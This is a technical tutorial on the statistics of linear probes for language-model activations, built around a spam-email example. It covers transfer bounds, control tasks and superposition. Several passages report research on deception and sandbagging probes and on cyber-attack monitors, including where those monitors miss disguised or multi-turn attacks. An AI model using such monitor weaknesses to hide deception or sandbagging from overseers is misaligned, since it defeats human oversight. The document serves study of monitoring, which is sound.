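1. If h is wrong on one of this year's emails, then either g is wrong too or h and g disagree. So R_new(h) is at most R_new(g) plus the share of this year's emails on which h and g disagree.
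2. By the definition of D, that share is at most D larger than it was last year.
3. Last year, h and g could only disagree where at least one of them was wrong, so the share was at most R_old(h) + R_old(g).

Adding these up gives the bound.

#### The divergence

D doesn't depend on labels, so the researcher can use unlabelled emails to estimate it, but she has too few to do so reliably. If she collects 2,000 emails from each year, she has 4,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, and linear classifiers can label them in every possible way. One classifier labels every email as spam, and another labels only this year's emails as spam. The two disagree on all of last year's emails and none of this year's, so her estimate of D is 1, the highest possible value. She would get the same estimate if both samples came from the same year.

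A lower limit on D is easier to find. She can train a second probe to tell the two years apart and test it on further emails. If it is right on 95% of each year's emails, it disagrees with a classifier that always answers "last year" on 95% of this year's emails and 5% of last year's, so D is at least about 0.9. If the spam probe's true error on last year's emails is 10%, the bound is then at least 100% even without λ, which makes it vacuous. The second probe could be this accurate just because the mail server now adds a new footer, which might have no effect on the spam probe.

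#### The joint error

λ poses a deeper problem. Suppose 20% of all emails are marketing newsletters. Last year's annotators labelled them ordinary, while this year's label them spam, and the emails themselves haven't changed. D is zero, and a probe that was perfect last year now errs on 20%. For every newsletter, any classifier is wrong by one of the two standards, so λ is at least 0.2. In the alternative case, in which the annotators didn't change their minds, the researcher would have exactly the same data: last year's emails with labels and this year's without. No calculation on these data can tell her which case she is in. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) accordingly calls this term nonestimable.

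She could bound λ, the last term, if she had labels for this year's emails, by measuring some classifier's error on both years. But with 738 of those labels she could measure her own probe's error directly, with a margin of ±5 points, and would no longer need the bound.

Labelling rules are usually more stable than in the newsletter example, but λ can be large even when no email changes its label. Suppose a layer represents ordinary French emails exactly as it represents English spam, and French spam exactly as it represents ordinary English emails. If half the emails in each language are spam, the representations of the two languages have the same distribution. Yet a probe that is perfect in English gets every French email wrong, and λ is 1. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, 2019) constructs a simple counterexample of this kind, showing that matching representations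 and a low error on the old population don't guarantee a low error on the new one, because the distribution within each class can still change.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions about the two populations a learner needs if it has labels only from the old one. Even under strong assumptions, the learner may need a very large number of examples. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that this number can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even if a small set of classifiers contains one that is perfect on the new population. In some settings most of the examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to collect, but the number of possible texts is astronomical.

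A probe can still transfer well when the bound is vacuous and so guarantees nothing, because the populations may differ mainly in directions that the probe ignores.

### How well probes transfer in practice

The forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports an early test of this on Llama-2-13b-chat, a language model from 2023. About 1,500 linear probes were each trained to recognise correct answers in one of 18 datasets and then tested on the others. From layer 13 upwards, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on the new dataset. The best probe reached 92.8% on average. This measure is generous, because if a directly trained probe is 90% accurate, tossing a coin would score 56%.

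#### Deception

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that a deception probe transferred unevenly to other datasets. They trained a logistic probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered honestly or deceptively, using layer 15 because it had transferred best in an earlier study. They then tested the probe on two datasets about insider trading, Confirm and Report, and one about sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging, where 0.5 is guessing.

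The activations did contain the necessary information. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 directions in which the role-playing activations varied most and used only these to train new probes on labelled examples from each new dataset. In cross-validation, those probes reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The original probe had therefore learned a direction that suited role-playing but not the new datasets.

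To test whether the role-playing data could have produced a better probe, they selected directions one at a time. At each step they added the direction that most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, but always trained the probe's weights on role-playing examples. With 8 to 15 directions, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on sandbagging. Choosing the same number of directions by variance, or by how much the original probe relied on them, did much worse on these two datasets.

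This selection used labels from the new datasets, which a researcher facing an unknown population doesn't have. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the examples at both ends of each direction and asked it to rate how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. They did this twice and kept the 19 directions that received the highest rating both times. The AUROC was then 0.881 on Report, closing 78% of the gap to the label-based selection, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. They acknowledge that the results come from one language model and one training dataset. The method may help a probe transfer, but a language model's ratings don't bound the probe's error on an unlabelled population.

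#### High-stakes conversations

The probes of McKenzie and colleagues transferred much better. They were trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for messages written only by GPT-4o, yet the mean AUROC on the six external datasets was above 0.91. The best probes learned how much weight to give each token, so they were not plain linear probes, but a linear probe averaged over all tokens was only slightly worse. As few as 32 labelled examples from the external datasets improved the probes further.

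Two features of the experiment make transfer easier than it might be in deployment. GPT-4o labelled both the training messages and the external datasets, so the labelling standard stayed the same, which helps to keep λ small. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases from both. Despite its high AUROC, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a separate test with hand-written prompts, it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but no longer did so when McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency".

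#### Short and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied a shift they knew about in advance. They trained most of their probes for cyber attacks on short prompts and also tested them on long prompts that contained a harmful request among large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the share of attacks each probe missed and how often it flagged harmless long prompts.

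| Probe | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because it averages scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each token of a 500-token request scores +4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages +4, but adding it to 900,000 tokens of code raises the overall average only from −1 to −0.997. Using the highest moving average instead detects the request, but it also gives a harmless prompt of that length hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger an alarm.

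The attention probe weights tokens by learned importance. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in its training, it did well on both short and long prompts. An attention probe could therefore classify both lengths well, but training on short prompts alone didn't produce one that did. Adding the long prompts made training take 22 times the resources. The last probe in the table takes the highest score over windows of ten tokens, and it coped with long prompts after training only on short ones. Because they knew that prompt length would change, they could design a probe for it. Other changes remained difficult for this probe, which missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised in a story.

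Transfer therefore ranged from nearly complete to almost none, and the error on the original population did little to predict which. The linear probe that missed 99.1% of long attacks missed only 13.7% of short ones. In all of these studies, the researchers needed labels from the new data to learn how well a probe transferred.

### A theorem that covers pretraining as well

The bounds discussed so far take the representation as given. They limit how far a trained probe falls short of the best linear probe, but they can't predict how good the best linear probe is. Predicting that requires a theory of what pretraining puts into the representation. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) provides one for networks that learn from unlabelled images.

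In contrastive learning, the network sees altered versions of an image, called views, made for example by cropping it or changing its colours. Training gives two views of the same image similar representations and keeps views of unrelated images apart. HaoChen and colleagues minimise

−2 E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²],

where f(x) is the k-dimensional representation of a view, x⁺ is another view of the same image, and x⁻ is a view of an independently drawn image.

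Now imagine a graph in which every possible view is a point, and an edge connects two views if some image could have produced both. The theorem makes three main assumptions about it:

- One can predict the label from a single view with an error of at most α, so edges between views of different classes are rare.
- The graph consists of at most m clusters, each well connected internally. A number ρ measures how well, and k must be larger than 2m.
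- Some network in the family being trained can reach the lowest possible loss.

The error of the best linear probe is then at most of order α/ρ², apart from logarithmic factors.

The reason is easiest to see with two classes and equally likely views. Suppose each view gets the value 1 if the best guess from that view alone is a dog, and 0 if it is a cat. Two views of one image get different values with probability at most 2α, so the values hardly ever change along an edge. Patterns that change this little consist mainly of the graph's leading eigenvectors. Minimising the loss makes the network compute those eigenvectors, up to a linear transformation and a rescaling of each view that doesn't affect a probe's predictions. A linear probe can therefore reproduce the values with a mean squared error of at most α/μ, where μ is the smallest normalised change along edges among the patterns that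 the k eigenvectors leave out. If α is 0.0001 and μ is 0.05, this error is at most 0.002. A prediction on the wrong side of ½ has a squared error of at least ¼, so at most 0.8% of views get such a prediction.

With finite data, the bound for the trained probe has three parts:

1. (α/ρ²) · log k
2. (ck/Δ²) · [complexity of the network family + √(ln(2/δ)/N) + δ]
3. rC√(k/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

The first part depends on the population and would remain even with unlimited data. The second comes from having only N unlabelled images for pretraining. In it, Δ is a gap between two eigenvalues, c depends on k and on the size of the network's outputs, and the complexity is a Rademacher complexity that shrinks as N grows. The third comes from having only n labelled examples for the probe. In it, r is the number of classes and C limits the size of the probe's weights. The first two parts together bound the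 approximation error, and the third bounds the estimation error. The network's complexity appears only in the second part, which depends on the unlabelled data, and this explains how pretraining can reduce the number of labels needed.

The theorem doesn't give useful numbers for a probe like the researcher's. It requires C to be at least 2(k + 1). With k = 4,096, two classes and 2,000 labels, the third part is more than 23,000, ignoring an unspecified constant. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ labels. With this condition on C, the number of labels needed grows with k³, rather than in proportion to k as HaoChen and colleagues write.

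Applying the theorem to a large language model would also require new assumptions. Language models learn to predict the next token, so there are no pairs of views and no graph of this kind. One could connect passages that are likely to have the same continuation. But an honest and a deceptive answer can use the same words and differ only in whether they are true in context, so passages with different labels might be closely connected, which would make α large. The number of clusters might also exceed half the dimension, which is only 2,048 in the running example. Checking either assumption would require measuring properties of a graph over all possible passages. The experiments of HaoChen and colleagues used images, so they provide no evidence about text.

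The theorem still requires the unlabelled images and the probe's labelled examples to come from the same population, and its guarantee applies only to that population.

### Bounds on a language model's own loss

Non-vacuous generalisation bounds also exist for language models themselves, and readers could easily mistake these for guarantees about probes. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained such bounds in 2024 by compressing a model's weights. A model with a shorter description belongs to a smaller set of possible models, so a bound over the whole set is tighter. However, compression made the model considerably worse.

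Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compress the model's activations rather than its weights. They pass the activations of a middle layer through a sparse autoencoder, keep only the features in a chosen pool, and feed the reconstruction back into the model. They then count the possible pools. For Gemma-2B, with 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, they obtain a bound of 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 bits for guessing uniformly among all tokens. In one breakdown of the bound, the measured loss with the restricted features contributes 6.39 bits, the difference between the reconstruction and the original activations 0.50, inputs that need features outside the pool 0.12, the number of possible pools 6.49, and sampling error about 0.1.

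The largest term in the bound, 6.49 bits, is too large because it overcounts the possible feature pools. The pool contains 15,985 of the 16,384 features, and the formula used to count such pools gives a number larger than the total number of subsets of the 16,384 features. Using the exact count reduces the term to about 2.2 bits and the bound to about 9.3 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal treat the model as fixed before they draw the sequences, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its measured loss. It adds less than 0.1 bits, which would give a bound of about 7 bits. They concede that this bound is tighter than theirs, but defend their method as a way to link generalisation to the structure of the activations. Both bounds require test sequences that are independent of the model. The sequences come from C4, a collection of web text that they take to represent the models' training distribution.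 If Gemma-2B saw the same pages in pretraining, the bounds might not hold for new pages.

These bounds limit a model's average error in predicting the next token over a population of text. They don't limit the error of a linear probe.

One reason the premises rarely hold is that the researcher chooses the label. If she labels every email by coin toss, the language model and its loss stay the same, but her probe is wrong on about half of all new emails. A realistic label may also have little to do with most next-token predictions. If knowing whether a speaker is lying reduces the loss by 10 bits on one token in 10,000, it reduces the average loss by only 0.001 bits per token.

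The loss also depends only on the model's outputs, and two models can have identical outputs but different activations. Suppose a layer stores two independent values *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is *a*. A linear probe can read *a* without error. Now suppose the layer instead stores *ab* and *b*, and the next layer multiplies them, which recovers *a* because *b*² = 1. The predictions and the loss are unchanged, but the best linear probe on the changed layer is wrong on a quarter of inputs.

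### The guarantees that survive

Guarantees are still possible, but only for a frozen network, fresh and independent examples, and a named population. Suppose the researcher samples her emails at random from those that reached one server in September, after the network's training data end. She can then state with 95% confidence that her probe misclassifies at most 11.7% of that server's September emails, by her annotators' standard. She must also name the version of the network, the layer and the token position, because an update to the network could change all the activations. The margin and PAC-Bayes bounds hold under the same conditions.

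She can extend the guarantee to October by assuming something about what has changed. Suppose at most 5% of October's emails come from new sources and the rest follow September's distribution, labels included. Even if the probe misclassifies every email from the new sources, its error is at most 0.95 × 11.7% + 5%, or 16.1%. Alternatively, she could assume that no type of email has become more than twice as common and that none has changed its label. Each type of mistake can then at most double in frequency, so the error is at most 23.4%. Both limits are far more useful than the general bound with D and λ, but only because she assumes what she would have to measure to use that bound. A spam campaign that raises fake invoices from 1 in 1,000 emails to 1 in 10 would break both assumptions.

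Regular testing requires fewer assumptions. Labelling 1,000 random emails every month gives a margin of ±5.6 points that, by the union bound, holds for all twelve months of a year at once with 95% confidence. Each interval describes only its own month, so the tests reveal a change only after it has happened.

For deception, the named population will usually be the cases produced by a procedure, such as a fixed set of instructions that testers use to provoke a model into lying. If a probe detects all 59 of 59 fresh, independent cases from that procedure, then with 95% confidence it misses at most 5% of the cases the procedure produces. Its miss rate on lies the model tells unprompted depends on how closely they resemble the provoked ones, and testing more cases from the same procedure can't establish that.

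## What an accurate or inaccurate probe says about the network

Suppose the researcher has her guarantee: with 95% confidence, her probe misclassifies at most 11.7% of the server's September emails. She now wants to conclude that the network represents whether an email is spam. Her argument would be:

1. The probe predicts the label on new emails.
2. It could not have done so from surface features of the emails, or by memorising things that recur in them.
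3. Therefore, the network encodes whether an email is spam.

The guarantee establishes only the first premise. To check the second, she can start by training a classifier on simple features of the text, such as its length and number of links. If that classifier is also right 90% of the time, the probe may just be detecting the same features in the activations.

Some shortcuts that make a probe accurate are harder to spot. *Before the Choice* had the language model Gemma-4-31B-it choose between two branches of a small graph, and tested whether probes could identify a state on the branch it had not chosen. In an exploratory analysis, one probe was right on both graphs in 69% of matched pairs. But each graph had only two possible states at that state's depth in the graph, one per branch. A control that predicted the state on the chosen branch and then named the other one was right on 82% of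 pairs. The probe's accuracy was therefore no evidence that the model represented the branch it had not chosen.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the first layer of ELMo. The control task, which Voita and Titov later used, gave each distinct word a fixed random tag. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the two tasks selectivity.

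| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These accuracies come from sentences outside the training set. The probe can still use what it memorised, because new sentences consist mostly of familiar words. Suppose the control task randomly labels "bank" an adverb. The representations of "bank" resemble one another across sentences, so the probe can learn to label them "adverb", even in sentences it has never seen. The highest possible accuracy on the control task is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest.

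The held-out test is still accurate in this case, since the linear probe would get about 71% of the random tags right in similar new sentences. But that success has nothing to do with grammar, so a small generalisation gap doesn't imply high selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, a common method against overfitting that randomly switches off inputs or units during training, did not reliably make nonlinear probes more selective.

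Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe predict both real and random tags.

A selectivity of 26 points means that the real tags are easier to read from the representation than random ones. Those 26 points may not come from grammatical knowledge in the network. The real tags could be easier to read because nouns have similar word embeddings, in which case the network need not have used the sentence at all. Words such as "run" would provide a stricter test, because the word alone doesn't determine whether it is a noun or a verb.

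Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design control tasks for properties of whole sentences. The researcher needs something that recurs across emails, such as the sender, so she could toss a coin for each sender and give all of that sender's emails the resulting label. If a probe predicts these labels on new emails from the same senders, it can memorise senders. She can then split the real data by sender, as with the mass mailings. If the spam probe is still right 90% of the time, memorised senders don't explain its accuracy.

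### Random labels and random embeddings in 2026

Some recent studies use a similar-sounding control that tests much less. In *What are They Thinking*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short texts, using seven language models. As a control, they randomised either the training labels or the tokens used to compute the training embeddings, then evaluated the probe on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50%, and they concluded that the probes were not learning the concepts themselves.

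However, this control would give about 50% for any probe, even a nonlinear one that memorises every training example. If each training label is a coin toss, every set of labels is as likely as its reverse. Reversing the labels reverses the probe's predictions, so the two probes' accuracies on the original test set add up to 100% and average 50%. Random tokens have the same effect if they contain no trace of the original text. Hewitt and Liang's control is informative because it applies the same random rule to training and test data, so a probe that memorises the rule gets a high score.

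In another, more useful control, they compressed the 4,096-dimensional representations of Llama-3-8B to 80 numbers, and the ambition probe was still 80% to 88% accurate at the three layers tested. A probe with 80 weights has little capacity to memorise separate facts about thousands of words.

An accurate probe can still rely on surface features. In a study by Abdelwahab and colleagues, a probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy from the average of the model's input embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before any layer processes the text. Probes on the last token's representation reached 91% or 92% in the middle and final layers. Those layers therefore added only 4 or 5 percentage points to the accuracy from the averaged embeddings, although their probes beat guessing by over 40.

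Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that word averages aren't enough in longer texts. They applied their probes to 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. Scores based on the latest token rose and fell with the concept, while scores based on the average of all tokens so far did not. But both scores used layer 13 activations, so the average failed even though it included the network's processing. It probably failed because two sentences have little effect on an average over a whole story. Averaging the input embeddings over one sentence at a time would be a fairer comparison.

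### An untrained network as the null hypothesis

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for testing so many regions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems and proposes testing probes against networks with random weights.

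The procedure is to create B random versions of the network, train the same kind of probe on each, and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the trained network is another draw from the same distribution as the B random networks, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

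If the researcher tests 32 layers separately and uses the union bound, she needs a p of at most 0.05/32 for at least one layer, which takes at least 639 random networks. She needs far fewer if she compares the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. This is a single test, so 19 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.05.

The study tried the method on three tasks with 100 random networks each. In the first, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from BERT's average activations. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. In the second task, which used parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

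A random network can do this well because it still receives the words and turns each one into an arbitrary but fairly consistent vector. A probe can then learn which vectors go with "awful" and "wonderful". But the result doesn't show that BERT's training is irrelevant to sentiment, because the probes had only 900 training reviews for 768 dimensions, and estimation error could have hidden a real difference.

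In the third task, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. This time the random networks kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was well beyond chance. The trained layers therefore contributed something, but much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

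The right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing from class frequencies | Can the probe predict the label from the representation at all? |
| Classifier on features of the text | Does the representation help more than those features? |
| Control task with random labels for words or senders | How well can the probe memorise things that recur? |
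| Network with all weights random | Has training made the label easier to read? |
| Trained embeddings, later layers random | Have the trained layers made the label easier to read? |
| Network at earlier stages of training | When did the label become readable? |

The study also suggests randomly rotating the representations as a null hypothesis, but this doesn't work for a linear probe trained and tested on the rotated vectors. Rotating the probe's weights w along with each representation h leaves w · h and the length of w unchanged, so the probe is exactly as accurate as before.

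### Should a probe be allowed to learn the task?

Hewitt and Liang treat it as a problem if a probe learns the task itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, see probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the representation R. As Belinkov summarises their argument, researchers should then use the most complex probe available. For any probe,

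I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − (average cost per new label in bits).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is what remains once the representation is known. No probe can encode new labels at a lower average cost than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the highest. Suppose the researcher's linear probe needs 0.4 bits per email and a nonlinear one 0.3. Since half the emails are spam, H(T) is 1 bit, and the representation contains at least 0.7 bits about the label. It doesn't matter whether the nonlinear probe learned to recognise spam by itself. (With few examples, the most complex probe may overfit and give a worse bound than a simple one.)

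On this view, it is often true that the network encodes whether a text is spam, but we learn little about the network from this. The network computes its representation from the text, so the representation can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If the network gives every text a different vector, the representation contains exactly as much information about the label as the text, and even an untrained network can do this.

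To make the measure more informative, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues compare the representation with a reduced version c(R), for example one that retains only the word's identity. The gain I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) measures how much the context adds. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls, so the two camps differ more in what they want to measure than in their controls.

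Someone who only needs a spam filter should let the probe learn whatever helps. A claim about the network, however, requires a limit on the probe, because otherwise the probe could compute the property itself. One reason to choose a linear limit is that a typical layer begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer can pick up a linearly readable property in one step (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*). Voita and Titov instead allow complex probes and penalise their complexity through the code length.

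A network may not use a property even if a linear probe can predict it from the network's representations. Belinkov describes experiments in which networks were trained on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' representations. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the representation and observe what happens to the output.

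### When a probe fails

Low probe accuracy may only mean that the probe had too little training data, although Belinkov quotes studies that interpret it as a sign that a representation lacks a property. Suppose the representations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, and the two classes are equally common normal distributions whose averages lie one standard deviation apart. The best linear probe is right 69% of the time. A probe that uses the difference between class averages would typically reach only 57% with 2,000 training examples and 52% with 200. On 1,000 test examples, 52% can't be distinguished from guessing.

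A positive control helps detect this problem. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind, with the same number of examples, on a property that the representation almost certainly contains. If the second probe also fails, the first probe's failure on the property of interest is uninformative.

The first probe in *Before the Choice* correctly identified a state on the rejected branch for only 2% of pairs, about as often as guessing would. Later checks showed that it couldn't reliably identify states printed in the prompt either. In a redesigned experiment, the positive control was to pick out which of twelve candidate states followed the chosen action. The probe scored each candidate by comparing a low-rank linear transformation of the activation with a vector for that candidate.

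Accuracy on this control rose steeply with the number of training cases, but was still only 0.752 with 852 cases. This was below the minimum of 0.80 set in advance, so the failure on the rejected branch was not yet interpreted. With more data, the control reached 0.886 on new graphs. The same kind of probe also identified which state continued the chosen branch with an accuracy of 0.756, but its accuracy for the rejected branch was only 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

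This is much better evidence than the first failure. It suggests that this kind of probe can't read the rejected continuation well in the condition tested, but it doesn't show that the information is absent, partly because the positive controls may have been easier. Accuracy on the rejected branch was 0.703 when the prompt listed the rules in a different order.

The researcher can make a positive control as hard as she likes by planting a signal. She could assign random labels to her emails, add a fixed vector to the representations of one class, and find the smallest vector that the probe detects with 2,000 examples. If the probe detects only large vectors, then when it fails on a real property, the network may still encode that property weakly.

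### Stored but not linearly readable

More data doesn't help if the best linear probe is itself inaccurate. Garg and colleagues study how this can happen even when the network stores every property, or feature, as a direction. They assume that there are m features with values z₁ to z_m between −1 and 1, of which at most k are nonzero for any one text. Linear representation means that the activation vector is the sum

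h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where aᵢ is the direction for feature i. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is also a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ · h is within ε of zᵢ. Substituting the sum for h gives

bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The last sum is interference from the other active features. If there are more features than dimensions, it can't be zero for every feature and every text.

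The total interference from k features stays below ε if each contributes less than ε/k, even when all the contributions have the same sign. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of around 1/√d, and the largest overlap among m of them is around √(log m / d). For a fixed ε, about k² log m dimensions are therefore enough to keep the largest overlap below ε/k. Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions and probes can do much better, since at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions are necessary. They show that with fewer dimensions, some probe must overlap substantially with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so a text with those k features active would change the probe's reading by more than ε. A similar limit applies to features that are only on or off and to probes with a bias and a nonlinear output, such as logistic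 probes.

A nonlinear decoder can search for the combination of features with the smallest total size that produces h. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for this to work.

For example, suppose there are a million features and 30 are active at a time. Using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, the formulas give 30² × 13.8, or about 12,400, dimensions for linear decoding and 30 × 10.4, or about 310, for nonlinear decoding. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the first figure but doesn't quite double the second. A 4,096-dimensional layer could therefore store features that a nonlinear decoder recovers and some linear probes misread. The example doesn't prove that linear decoding would fail at this size, because the constants matter and the formula for the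 minimum number of dimensions linear decoding needs gives only about 2,800.

The k² requirement also covers the worst combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead what happens for a set of active features chosen independently of random directions. Some overlaps are then positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the total grows with √k and not with k. Without noise,

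d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

dimensions are enough to read all m features to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million features, 30 of them active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 4,040, constants included.

A single probe needs to read only one feature. By the same argument, with d dimensions and k active features, its reading is off by 0.5 or more with probability at most 2e^(−d/(8k)). In 4,096 dimensions, this is below 1% for up to 96 active features. So if the label is a feature that is either 0 or 1, and the number of active features is moderate, interference should rarely cause a linear probe to fail on typical texts.

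The feature directions in a trained network need not be random. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, which helps when both are present. But a probe for "Christmas" that relies on "December" also being present might fail on a text about Christmas in July. The worst case also matters if someone writes texts to mislead a monitor.

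Garg and colleagues also show that the probe vector can point in a different direction from the one the network uses to store the feature. Suppose spam is stored along (1, 0) and the presence of links along (1, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) reads spam perfectly because it is at right angles to the links direction, but it is at 45 degrees to the spam direction. In higher dimensions, the probe vector and the feature's direction can be almost at right angles. An accurate probe's weights therefore show how to read the feature, but not necessarily which direction to add to the activations to change it.

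If a linear probe passes its positive controls but fails on the property of interest, the researcher can try a nonlinear one. Success would show that the information is present in a form a linear probe can't read well. But nonlinear probes are also better at memorising, as the 92.8% on random tags shows, so she would need to keep the probe small and repeat the control task. If the nonlinear probe fails too, she can conclude only that neither kind of probe could read the property at that layer and token position with the data she had.
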